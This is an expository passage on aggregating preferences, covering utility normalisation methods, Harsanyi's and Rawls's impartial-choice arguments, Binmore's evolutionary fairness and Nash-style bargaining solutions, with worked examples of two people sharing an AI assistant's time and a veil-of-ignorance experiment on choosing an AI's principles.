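Peitler and Schlag's proof shows where the equal ranges come from. Suppose there are only two options, one where Ann gets all the AI's time and one where Bob does. Suppose also that a rule ranks Ann's option higher, and that Ann and Bob then swap preferences. An anonymous rule ignores who holds which preferences, so its ranking must stay the same. But the swap has the same effect as exchanging the labels of the two options, so if labels don't matter either, the ranking must reverse. The rule can satisfy both requirements only by treating the options as equally good. In a weighted sum, that means the step from worst to best counts the same for both people.

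This argument is persuasive only if the rule may consider nothing but preferences. If Bob wants the AI to run a hospital and Ann wants it to solve crosswords, the two options still tie, unless a longer list of options reveals that Bob or Ann cares more. Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. The added axiom applies when two people have conflicting preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, so the result depends heavily on what "equal strength" means for two different people.

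The choice of scale can change practical recommendations. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that sells to students and adults and has no production costs. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or it can charge everyone $30. Economists usually add up consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers' willingness to pay exceeds the price:

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
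| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Students' normalised utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' normalised utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Total surplus is higher with a single price than with separate prices for students and adults. Range normalisation divides each group's surplus by the most it could get, which is its surplus if the product were free. If the groups are equally large, the normalised sum is higher with separate prices, because a single price lowers the students' surplus by a larger fraction of their maximum than it raises the adults' surplus as a fraction of theirs. The normalised sum is higher with a single price only if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers.

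### Equal spread

Sen objected in 1970 that range normalisation isn't the only even-handed method. We could, for instance, give each person's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all that person's options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compared several methods of this kind, each of which makes some statistical property the same for everyone. They wrote mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true and want to weigh the theories against each other, a problem with the same mathematical form. In the example of the AI's time, if every division from 0 to 1 counts equally, the methods give these results:

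| Property made equal | *k* | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 1.22 | 0.625 |
| Average distance from the median | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| Average difference between two random options | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Best minus average | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Average minus worst (Sen's example) | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Ann's utilities have a variance of 1/12 and Bob's have a variance of 1/18. Multiplying Bob's utilities by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22, makes the variances equal and raises his share of the time from 0.25 to 0.375.

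Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by whether they give everyone an "equal say". They reject the last two because each favours one of two people with mirror-image preferences, though neither person seems to deserve more influence. For example, one person may find most options good and a few terrible, while the other finds most options bad and a few wonderful.

Their case against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. On her utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence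 in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Among people, the same method gives a lot of weight to anyone who sees every option as either perfect or worthless. Someone who cares about many smaller differences gets less weight, because the extremes use up most of the scale.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In the first, someone who finds all options equally good has no effect on which option has the highest sum, so we can measure people's influence by how far their utilities are from being all the same. If someone's utilities for two options are −4 and 1, the nearest pair of equal numbers is −1.5 and −1.5, and the straight-line distance between the two pairs is about 3.5. For utilities of 3 and 4, the distance is about 0.7. Making these distances equal for everyone makes the variances equal. But if we measure distance by the largest gap between a utility and the equal number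 that replaces it, the argument supports equal ranges, and if we add up the gaps, it supports equal total distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct.

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we give someone slightly more weight. If their power is just the chance that this changes the decision, equal power requires equal average differences in utility between options. If power also depends on how much better the new decision is for that person, equal power requires equal variances. Variance normalisation is the only method that both arguments support, so they tentatively prefer it. One objection to their approach, that nobody can be unfair to a moral theory, doesn't apply when the competing utilities belong to people.

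### Which options count

All of these methods depend on the list of options. Suppose a law guarantees Bob at least a quarter of the AI's time. The law rules out only divisions that give Ann more than 0.75, and range normalisation would not have chosen any of those. But Ann's utilities now run from 0 to 0.75 and Bob's from 0.5 to 1, so *k* rises to 1.5 and Ann's share falls to about 0.44.

Adding an option can change the shares just as much. Suppose the AI could also publish Bob's private messages, which Bob considers as far below getting no time as getting all the time is above it. Ann finds it no worse than getting no time. Bob's range doubles, *k* falls to 0.5 and Ann's share rises to about 0.94. Bob loses most of his time with the AI because of an option that nobody wants. Variance normalisation also depends on how finely we divide the list of options. If the only options are giving Ann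 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, it gives her 0.75, compared with 0.625 when every possible division is included.

Peitler and Schlag prove that, within a set of otherwise standard axioms, a planner has two ways to rank options. The first is to consider only the available options and let the ranking of two options change when others become unavailable. The second is to keep the ranking fixed and consider every option that could arise in the setting, available or not. Both lead to relative utilitarianism, with each person's utility range taken over the available options in the first case and over all possible options in the second. In both cases, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others if, for every person, its utility falls within the range those others already set.

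They recommend the first version for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the second for public policy, where officials make a series of decisions that should be consistent. They also warn that a planner who can adjust the context for each application could justify almost any choice. Fixing the list in advance makes this harder, but somebody still has to decide what counts as possible.

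The first version can lead to inconsistent decisions. With only two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the sum is a majority vote. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method in their family can produce cycles like this if it sets new scales for each decision. Such methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone, even if one person hardly cares.

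They would instead equalize the average variance over all the decisions someone might face, weighting each decision by the probability the decision-maker would assign it before seeing any evidence. They admit this is much harder to apply, since we rarely know where an option stands among everything that could happen. For a group, it also requires one set of probabilities for everybody.

### Lying about preferences

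A person who knows how utilities are scaled can gain by misreporting theirs. Bob could claim that he needs 90% of the AI's time for one large job, and that less is worthless to him and more adds nothing. His reported utility is then 1 if he gets at least 90% and 0 otherwise. Range normalisation gives him 90% and Ann 10%, because the utilities then sum to 1.1, while giving Ann everything yields a sum of only 1. Bob's true utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. Variance normalisation picks the same division. If Ann tells the same lie, the best divisions under either method all give one of them at least 90%, and the sum does not determine which.

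Choosing a different statistic would not solve this. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post from joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator. Anyone who uses these methods therefore needs some way to learn people's preferences other than asking them.

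### Weights that stay the same when preferences change

Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of utility functions as given. If Bob became as willing to take risks as Ann, the theorem would apply to the new utility functions too, but it doesn't connect the new weights with the old ones. Sen objected that this isn't yet utilitarianism, which gives people the same weight whatever they want.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered with a "multi-profile" version of the theorem, in which a rule ranks gambles for every possible list of individual utility functions. Mongin kept the Pareto principle and the requirement that society's ranking follow expected utility theory, and added the condition that the ranking of two options may depend only on the utilities people get from those two. The rule must then use the same weights for every list. If it is also anonymous, meaning that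 it ignores who has which utility function, all the weights are equal.

But this rule uses utility functions rather than preferences, so its answer still changes if we double Bob's numbers. Mongin also showed that if we require the ranking to stay the same whenever we rescale any one person's utilities, then under the same Pareto and two-option conditions, one person must be a dictator. This is because if Ann and Bob both had positive weight, we could reverse some of society's rankings by making one person's numbers large enough. Relative utilitarianism avoids this result only because it breaks the two-option condition, since an option's normalised utility depends on which other options are on the list.

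D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, stay closer to Harsanyi by keeping everyone's preferences fixed and varying only the utility functions that represent them. In their framework, the independence condition on society's ranking is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's utilities and multiply everyone's by the same positive number. The ranking can therefore depend on how people's gains and losses compare, but not on who is better off. This explains how an assumption about gambles leads to a sum of utilities, and why it rules out, for example, always helping the worst-off person.

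### What comparisons between people could mean

Critics have suspected Harsanyi of assuming the interpersonal comparisons the theorem was supposed to deliver. Broome finds this assumption in the premise that society can rank any two options. If one option is better for Ann and worse for Bob than another, ranking the two requires weighing Ann's gain against Bob's loss. On Broome's reading, the theorem assumes that we can make comparisons of some kind and proves that they must take the utilitarian form. Mongin agrees that the premises contain the assumption but doubts that it has a single source, since it could also come from treating utility functions, and not just preferences, as the observer's data.

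Harsanyi denied that the theorem depended on interpersonal comparisons, and the philosopher Jacob Nebel has defended this position, holding that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. One way to make sense of this is to think of weights as prices. A shop can charge $1 for a litre of milk and $2 for a kilogram of flour without taking a view on whether a litre is more than a kilogram. If it starts to measure flour in half-kilograms, the number of units doubles, the price per unit halves, and the bill stays the same. Similarly, if we double Bob's utilities and halve his weight, society's ranking stays the same. The weights then express how much Ann's and Bob's utilities matter morally, and there need not be any further fact about whose gain is larger. This interpretation removes the paradox about doubling Bob's scale, but it makes equal weights no more natural a starting point than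 equal prices for a litre of milk and a kilogram of flour.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand a normalisation:

- It may describe a fact, such as that the best and worst options really matter equally to everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that equal ranges are the only possible comparison if utility just represents strength of preference.
- It may be a moral judgement. Perhaps a "utility monster" really does want everything far more than other people do, but it would be unfair to let one person's desires outweigh everyone else's.
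- It may be a device for reaching an equitable agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, as in voting systems where each voter scores the candidates from 0 to 1.

The factual reading is hard to believe if the range covers only the available options. It would imply that a law guaranteeing Bob a quarter of the AI's time makes him want the rest of it more. The reading is somewhat more plausible if the range covers a fixed list of everything that could happen to a person, but the other methods in the table would still give different answers for the same list. The other two readings avoid this problem, but they rely on a view about fairness that nobody has derived from individual preferences.

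### Inferring the weights from society's choices

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that the weights are hard to determine only because Harsanyi's society maximizes expected utility. Suppose a society instead always maximizes the utility of whoever is worse off. If Bob's original scale is comparable with Ann's, it will divide the AI's time where *x* equals √(1 − *x*), which gives Ann about 0.62. If the doubled scale is the right one, it will give her about 0.83. An observer could therefore infer the scale from the choice. But if a society maximizes a weighted sum and gives Ann 0.75, an observer can't tell whether it is using Bob's original scale with a weight of 1 or the doubled scale with a weight of one half.

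Mononen studies a broad family of rules in which society has a set of possible weightings of people's utilities and judges each option by the weighting that gives it the lowest total. If the set contains a single weighting, this is Harsanyi's rule, and if it contains all of them, society ranks options only by the utility of the worst-off person. Mononen proves that when people's preferences are varied enough, both the set of weightings and the relative scales of people's utilities can be inferred from society's choices if and only if every transfer of utility from one person to another would matter in some situation. If society ranks options by a mixture of average utility and the worst-off person's utility, giving even a small share to the worst-off person's utility is enough to meet this condition. Mononen therefore calls utilitarianism a "knife-edge case".

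These rules can also rank a fair coin toss above giving a kidney to either patient outright, as Diamond wanted. But an observer learns from them only how a particular society compares its members. Another society with the same members could satisfy the same axioms and compare them differently, so the result does not help someone who has not decided how to compare Ann with Bob.

### A sum that someone would refuse

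Even if everyone agreed on a scale, someone might refuse the result, like the staple AI that would not merge. Suppose that Ann could keep 80% of the AI's time without an agreement, while the rest would go unused. Any division that gives her between 80% and 100% is better for both of them than no deal. But the range-normalised sum over all divisions is highest when she gets 75%, so Ann would be better off without an agreement.

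*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses this kind of case to argue against choosing a compromise by normalising utilities. In its example, two agents each get 0 if both act only for themselves. The first could instead give up 1 to raise the second's utility by 3. The second's only alternative would lower its own utility by 1 and the first's by 3. If the four possible outcomes count equally, both agents' utilities have the same variance, so the sum of normalised utilities is highest when the first agent makes its sacrifice and gets nothing in return.

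The example is weaker than it looks, because the second agent has nothing to offer and no deal could have benefited the first. Ann's case is stronger, since she and Bob could both gain, yet maximizing the sum leaves her with less than she already has. Treutlein suspects that any method that fixes the scales first and accepts whatever outcome follows has this problem, and suggests using a bargaining solution to choose the outcome directly. Any efficient outcome still maximizes some weighted sum, so the weights can be worked out afterwards.

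A utilitarian can reply that people sometimes have a moral obligation to accept a loss, and that Ann should give up 5% of the AI's time if it does Bob more good than it does her. This is a coherent view of what would be best, but it gives Ann no reason to sign the agreement if she is self-interested.

Peitler and Schlag's version for bargaining avoids the problem by counting only options that everyone likes at least as much as no deal. Ann's utilities then run from 0.8 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to about 0.45. When both ranges are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sum is highest when Ann gets 95% of the time. Bob's preferences haven't changed, but his share falls from 25% to 5% because Ann can now do well without him.

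## Choosing without knowing who you will be

If Ann and Bob had to agree on a division before either knew who could do well without the other, Ann could not use her stronger position to get more. Harsanyi and Rawls both built theories of ethics on this kind of imagined choice. They disagreed about how a rational person would choose, so Harsanyi concluded that we should maximize average utility, and Rawls that we should make the outcome for the worst off as good as possible.

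### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first published the argument in 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem. It imagines an observer who ranks the options without knowing whose life they will then lead. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out three premises:

- Equal chances: one option is morally at least as good as another if and only if the observer would find it at least as good with an equal chance of taking each person's place.
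- Rationality: the observer's preferences meet the conditions of expected utility theory.
- Acceptance: when the observer considers life as a particular person, with that person's tastes and other traits, the observer ranks gambles exactly as that person does.

The acceptance premise stops the observer from imposing their own tastes on others. An old objection to the golden rule is that other people may not want what you want. Heath (1988) quotes Harsanyi's view that we fully follow the rule only if we judge each person's situation by that person's own preferences. The premise is missing from Harsanyi's 1953 paper and first appeared in a footnote two years later.

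Take a division that gives Ann a share *x* of the AI's time. By the first premise, its moral value is the value to the observer of a coin toss between being Ann with *x* and being Bob with 1 − *x*. By the second, that value is the average of two numbers, one for each life. Acceptance then tells us what the numbers look like. When the observer considers life as Ann, they rank gambles as Ann does, so their numbers are a rescaling of hers. The observer's number for being Ann is therefore *px* + *q*, and their number for being Bob is *r*√(1 − *x*) + *s*, where *p* and *r* are positive. The average is

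½(*px* + *r*√(1 − *x*)) + ½(*q* + *s*).

The second part is the same for every division, so the observer ranks divisions by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. With *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of living each life and maximizes average utility, measured on the observer's own scale. For a fixed group, average and total utility give the same ranking. The argument implies the Pareto principle without assuming it, because an option that is better for every person the observer might become is also better for the observer.

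The interpersonal comparison enters through *p* and *r*. Ann's preferences determine how the observer ranks lives as Ann, and Bob's determine how the observer ranks lives as Bob. Neither determines whether it is better to be Ann with all the AI's time or Bob with all of it, but a complete ranking requires that comparison.

Suppose an observer assigns the value 0 to being either person with none of the AI's time, and the value 1 to being either person with all of it. This observer gives Ann three quarters of the time. A second observer differs only in assigning the value 2 to being Bob with all the time, and so gives Ann none. Both observers are impartial and rational, and both respect Ann's and Bob's preferences. The aggregation theorem doesn't determine the weights, so here the observer supplies them, but the premises don't require two observers to supply the same ones.

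The economist Hammond considers a version in which the observer can also choose the probability of becoming each person. These choices would reveal more about the observer's scale. For instance, an observer might find life as Ann with half the AI's time as good as a coin toss between life as Bob with all of it and life as Bob with none. Hammond finds that this approach gives a unique way of ranking social outcomes, but the ranking still depends on the comparisons made by whoever is choosing.

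### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used a similar thought experiment to find an alternative to utilitarianism. People in his "original position" choose principles for the main institutions of their society. Behind the veil of ignorance, they don't know even their own idea of a good life. Rawls thought they would choose two principles (Le Pargneux, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, 2025). The first gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if there is equality of opportunity and the inequalities do the most good for the least advantaged.

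The last requirement, the difference principle, applies the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls measured people's positions by "primary goods", such as rights and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life, so the parties don't need to compare utilities as Harsanyi's observer does.

Rawls also gave the parties no evidence about how likely they are to end up in each position. To treat the positions as equally likely, he thought, they would need the rule, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to favour one. Rawls considered that too weak a basis for a choice that would affect a person's whole life. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this objection "spurious", and it does seem to miss Harsanyi's point. Harsanyi put equal chances into the thought experiment to make the observer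 give everyone the same consideration, not to estimate how likely each position is.

Rawls thought maximin suited the original position because the parties have no probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and other principles could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. He didn't recommend it for every choice under uncertainty.

A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, describes a game in which Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. These are their utilities at five of them, on scales that we assume to be comparable:

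| Place | Adam | Eve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 22 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 29 | 18 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 26 | 8 |

Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being Adam or Eve, expects 29 at place 8 and chooses it. An observer who follows maximin chooses place 6, where the worse-off person gets 26 instead of 18. The other five places have lower averages and lower minimums. Harsanyi can point out that utilities already reflect people's caution about gambles, so an observer who chose place 6 out of caution would count that caution twice. A follower of Rawls can reply that the gamble is imaginary. The real Eve gets 8 less at place 8 than at place 6, and she has no chance of being Adam to make up for it.

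### Small risks and large gains

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions when the worst outcome is very unlikely. Suppose you can take a dull, badly paid job in your own city or a much better one in a city you would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the better job is death. If you follow maximin, you take the dull job, however small the risk of a crash and however good the other job is.

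The same thing happens when the worst outcome falls on another person. Suppose a million people each have a utility of 50, and a policy would raise all but one of them to 100 and lower the last to 49. Maximin rules out the policy. Harsanyi's example was a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months even with the drug. The patient with cancer is worse off, so the difference principle seems to require giving that patient the drug.

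Rawls answered that maximin is a principle for the basic structure of society, and that a doctor or a job seeker may need different principles. Harsanyi replied that the scale of a decision cannot change which basic moral principle is right. The examples are also easy to scale up to a whole country, since its health service or road network imposes small risks of death on millions of people.

Rawls has a stronger argument from the special features of the original position. If people care little about gains above some minimum and could not bear to fall below it, a rule that secures the minimum looks sensible. But then their utility functions must rise steeply up to the minimum and flatten out above it, so an observer who maximized average utility would usually protect the minimum too. Maximin and average utility would still disagree when the risk of falling below the minimum was tiny, but maximin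 is hardest to defend in those cases.

Rawls also argued from what he called the "strains of commitment". People in the original position should agree only to principles they could keep, whoever they turned out to be. Someone might gamble on place 8, turn out to be Eve, and then refuse to go there.

### After the veil lifts

The game theorist Ken Binmore made this problem central to a theory of how fairness evolved. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) starts with vampire bats, which are likely to die if they go about sixty hours without blood. A bat that has fed will sometimes share blood with a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one, if the roostmate has shared before. The bats in effect insure each other against hunger. Early humans had a similar reason to share food, since two foragers could not know which of them would come home with nothing.

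Binmore guesses that in prehistory, people who could imagine being their own unlucky future selves later came to imagine being someone else. On this view, we use something like the original position all the time, mostly without noticing, to decide things like who goes through a door first. If he is right, this would explain why so many people find the veil of ignorance appealing.

Choosing behind a veil of ignorance would not explain why anyone keeps the resulting agreement. Harsanyi appealed to "moral commitment" and Rawls to a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) calls these appeals wishful thinking. The veil does not remove the temptation to break an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma.

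Binmore therefore distinguishes two cases. If some outside power can enforce the agreement, Harsanyi is right that rational people behind the veil would choose a utilitarian outcome. Without such a power, people can still cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because anyone who cheats may lose the benefits of future cooperation. Binmore argues that the agreement will then be egalitarian, with each person's gain over the status quo proportional to a "social index", a number that reflects how their society compares people.

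The meeting game illustrates why enforcement matters. If Adam and Eve fail to meet, they get 4 and 2. Compared with that, place 8 gives Adam a gain of 36 and Eve a gain of 16. Whoever turns out to be Eve would rather go back behind the veil and draw again, since the average gain there is 26. An outside power could hold her to the first draw, but without one she has no reason to accept it. Place 6 gives each of them a gain of 24, so if their social indices are equal, neither would gain by swapping roles.

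This version doesn't need a natural duty, but it gives up much of what made the veil attractive. Binmore expects social evolution to change the indices until the "fair" outcome is the one rational people would have reached by bargaining face to face. In the meeting game, Nash's bargaining solution, the subject of the next section, predicts place 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. Adam's index would then be one and a half times Eve's, and their society would call the result fair. Le Pargneux quotes Binmore's remark that the indices reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure". Binmore still hoped the theory could guide reform. Ślepowroński doubts that it can justify egalitarian policies, partly because a device that settles small everyday problems may not work for a whole country.

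### A king who knows he is king

Outside the thought experiment, people know who they are. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Cooperation Un-Veiled* gives the example of a king who benefits from oppressing his subjects. He might have agreed to ban oppression before he knew he would be king, but he has no reason to agree now.

The post also describes a society of a hundred men, numbered from weakest to strongest, who meet in random pairs. In each meeting the stronger man can take something from the weaker, who loses exactly as much as the stronger gains. A god enforces any agreement that the men sign. A general ban on such theft would benefit the weaker half, including Mr. 25, who is the stronger man in only a quarter of his meetings. It would hurt the stronger half, including Mr. 99. But Mr. 50 won't sign, because he can see that nobody stronger than him will, so he would give up his power over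 weaker men and gain no protection. Once he refuses, Mr. 49 has the same reason to refuse, and so on down to Mr. 2.

If each man had an equal chance of being any of the hundred, he would expect to gain as much from theft as he lost. He would be indifferent to a ban on theft, but would support a ban on any oppression that harmed the victims more than it benefited the oppressors. Behind the veil, the men would thus make an agreement that they would not sign in reality, where they know their own strength.

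Real kings cannot count on winning every fight, and according to the post, fear of being overthrown makes them behave somewhat better. That fear gives them a reason to make concessions, but only as many as their subjects can force from them.

Defenders of the veil can reply that they use it to define impartial judgement and never meant it to persuade the king to sign. If the king calls his rule just, he claims more than that it suits him, and he can test the claim by asking whether he would accept the rule without knowing his place in it. Harsanyi gives the observer an equal chance of being each person, which prevents the observer from favouring anyone. Rawls's parties, according to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, know only the characteristics and interests they share as "free and equal moral persons".

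This is a good defence of the veil as part of a moral theory, but its starting point is already moral. A king who doesn't care whether his rule is just has made no mistake about his own preferences. The argument therefore derives a moral claim about distribution from a moral claim about impartiality. That can still be useful to people who agree about impartiality but disagree about distribution. But those who accept the veil have drawn very different conclusions from it. Harsanyi used a veil to argue for maximizing average utility, Rawls for maximin, and Scott Garrabrant for Nash's bargaining rule. Impartiality alone does not determine what the veil should hide or how people should choose behind it.

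### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Rawls and Harsanyi also predicted different choices, and psychologists and economists have tested their predictions. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed data from 2,101 of them. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density, and expected a bonus for every tree they harvested themselves. The other three members were really bots.

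An AI assistant could also harvest trees for the group, and the participant chose its principle. It could help the most disadvantaged members, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others chose behind a veil. The last column of the table gives the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil, divided by the odds for participants who knew their field:

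| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant effect |

The first study's estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), and the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. In the fifth study, participants still saw charts of how each principle would distribute the trees. The veil may therefore affect choices only when the wording makes people think about who is disadvantaged.

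After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have done better under the other principle. Among them, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest and would now have done better by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%, respectively. This suggests that some people, unlike the king, will stand by an impartial choice after they learn that it is bad for them. But the extra round was hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by keeping their choice.

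Fear of ending up with a bad field does not seem to explain the results. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%. The second figure probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices afterwards and may have looked for a respectable reason. Still, few people need to be cautious about a harvest bonus of at most £1.50.

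The experiments offered only two principles, so they cannot show that people prefer maximin to every alternative. In earlier laboratory work, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found support for mixed rules that guarantee everyone a minimum and otherwise maximize the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such rules for AI. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil made people favour the greater good, which is closer to Harsanyi's prediction.

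More recently, psychologists have also studied imagined agreements without a veil of ignorance. Le Pargneux reviews research on "virtual bargaining", in which people work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then act on that agreement. People who reason this way know who they are and what they could get without a deal, so the agreements they imagine can reflect their bargaining power.

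## Nash's bargaining solution and its rivals

People who imagine what they would agree to still have to work out which agreement they would reach. If Ann and Bob get none of the AI's time without a deal, both prefer any division that gives each of them some to no deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible outcome for each combination of feasible set and disagreement point. Nash proposed the best-known one in a 1950 article that reduced bargaining to these two elements.

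### Four conditions on a bargain

Nash assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. He did not describe their offers and threats. Instead he set conditions that the result should meet, which later authors usually state as four:

- Efficiency: the bargainers never settle on an outcome if another feasible one is better for both.
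- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, so that (*b*, *a*) is feasible whenever (*a*, *b*) is, both people gain the same amount.
- Independence of scale: rescaling either person's utility function does not change which outcome they choose.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose some outcome from a large feasible set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

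The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's, but it is about what happens when options become unavailable, whereas Arrow's is about people's preferences over unavailable options.

Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the highest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. Ann gains *x* and Bob gains √(1 − *x*), so the product is highest when *x* is two thirds. Ann's utility is then about 0.667 and Bob's about 0.577, for a product of about 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles every product, so the rule still picks two thirds.

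Unlike a weighted sum, Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing utilities between people. It also never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without a deal. The range-normalised sum left Ann worse off when she could keep 80% of the AI's time on her own, whereas Nash's rule would give her about 93%.

Nash's own example involves Bill and Jack, who can swap nine small objects but have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the sum of their utilities. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Giving it up reduces his gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60. Whether the product rises depends on the percentage changes in the two gains,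 which are the same whatever scale is used to measure each person's utility.

### The proof

To follow Nash's proof with Ann and Bob, we first rescale both utility functions so that the division with the highest product of utilities gives each person exactly 1. This means multiplying Ann's utilities by 1.5 and Bob's by about 1.73. The two utilities at that division now add up to 2.

No other feasible outcome can have a higher sum on these scales. If one did, Ann and Bob could agree to a small chance of it and otherwise keep the original division. If the chance were small enough, this gamble would raise one person's expected utility by more than it lowered the other's, and the product would rise above 1. That is impossible, because the original division has the highest product.

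In a larger problem, Ann and Bob could have any two utilities that add up to 2 or less. This problem is the same for both of them, so by symmetry they get equal utilities, and by efficiency they get 1 each. Their real problem has fewer possible outcomes but still includes this one, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires them to choose it there too. Independence of scale lets us return to the original numbers, where this outcome gives Ann two thirds of the time.

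The proof works for any two people who can both gain from a deal and can agree on gambles. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that we can replace the assumption of efficiency with the requirement that both people do better than they would without a deal. Anyone who rejects the product rule therefore has to reject one of the other three conditions.

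### The main rivals

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition and proved that only one rule, different from Nash's, satisfies the new set of conditions. An example shows why they might want to replace it. Suppose an AI can follow one of three plans. One gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, another gives Bob 1 and Ann 0, and a compromise gives them 0.75 each. Nash's rule picks the compromise.

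An upgrade then adds a fourth plan, which gives Ann 1 and Bob 0.7. For any utility Ann might get, the most Bob can get is now at least as high as before, and usually higher. But the new plan has a product of 0.7, compared with 0.56 for the compromise, so Nash's rule switches to it and Bob loses from the upgrade. Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition rules this out by requiring that neither person end up worse off when new options leave each person's best possible gain unchanged.

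Their rule gives both people the same fraction of their best possible gain. After the upgrade, it picks a gamble between the new plan and Bob's favourite, which gives each an expected utility of about 0.77. When Ann and Bob share the AI's time, each could gain at most 1, so the rule sets *x* equal to √(1 − *x*), which gives Ann 0.618 of the time. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles both his gain and his best possible gain, so the division stays the same.

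Under this rule, new options can still hurt someone if they raise the other person's best possible gain. Kalai's egalitarian rule of 1977 avoids that by giving both people equal gains. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that the egalitarian rule fails independence of scale. When Ann and Bob share the AI's time, the egalitarian rule gives the same division as maximin, so Ann's share again depends on which of Bob's scales is comparable with hers.

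Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, give another argument for equal gains. In their model, two people divide raw materials, and each then uses their share to produce something privately. They require that neither person lose when somebody's technology improves. This may be fair between partners, and without it one person might gain by damaging the other's equipment. The requirement, together with efficiency and a weak form of symmetry, leads to the egalitarian rule. Chen and Maskin suggest avoiding comparisons between people by setting each person's best conceivable outcome to 1, but this is range normalisation again and needs the same defence.

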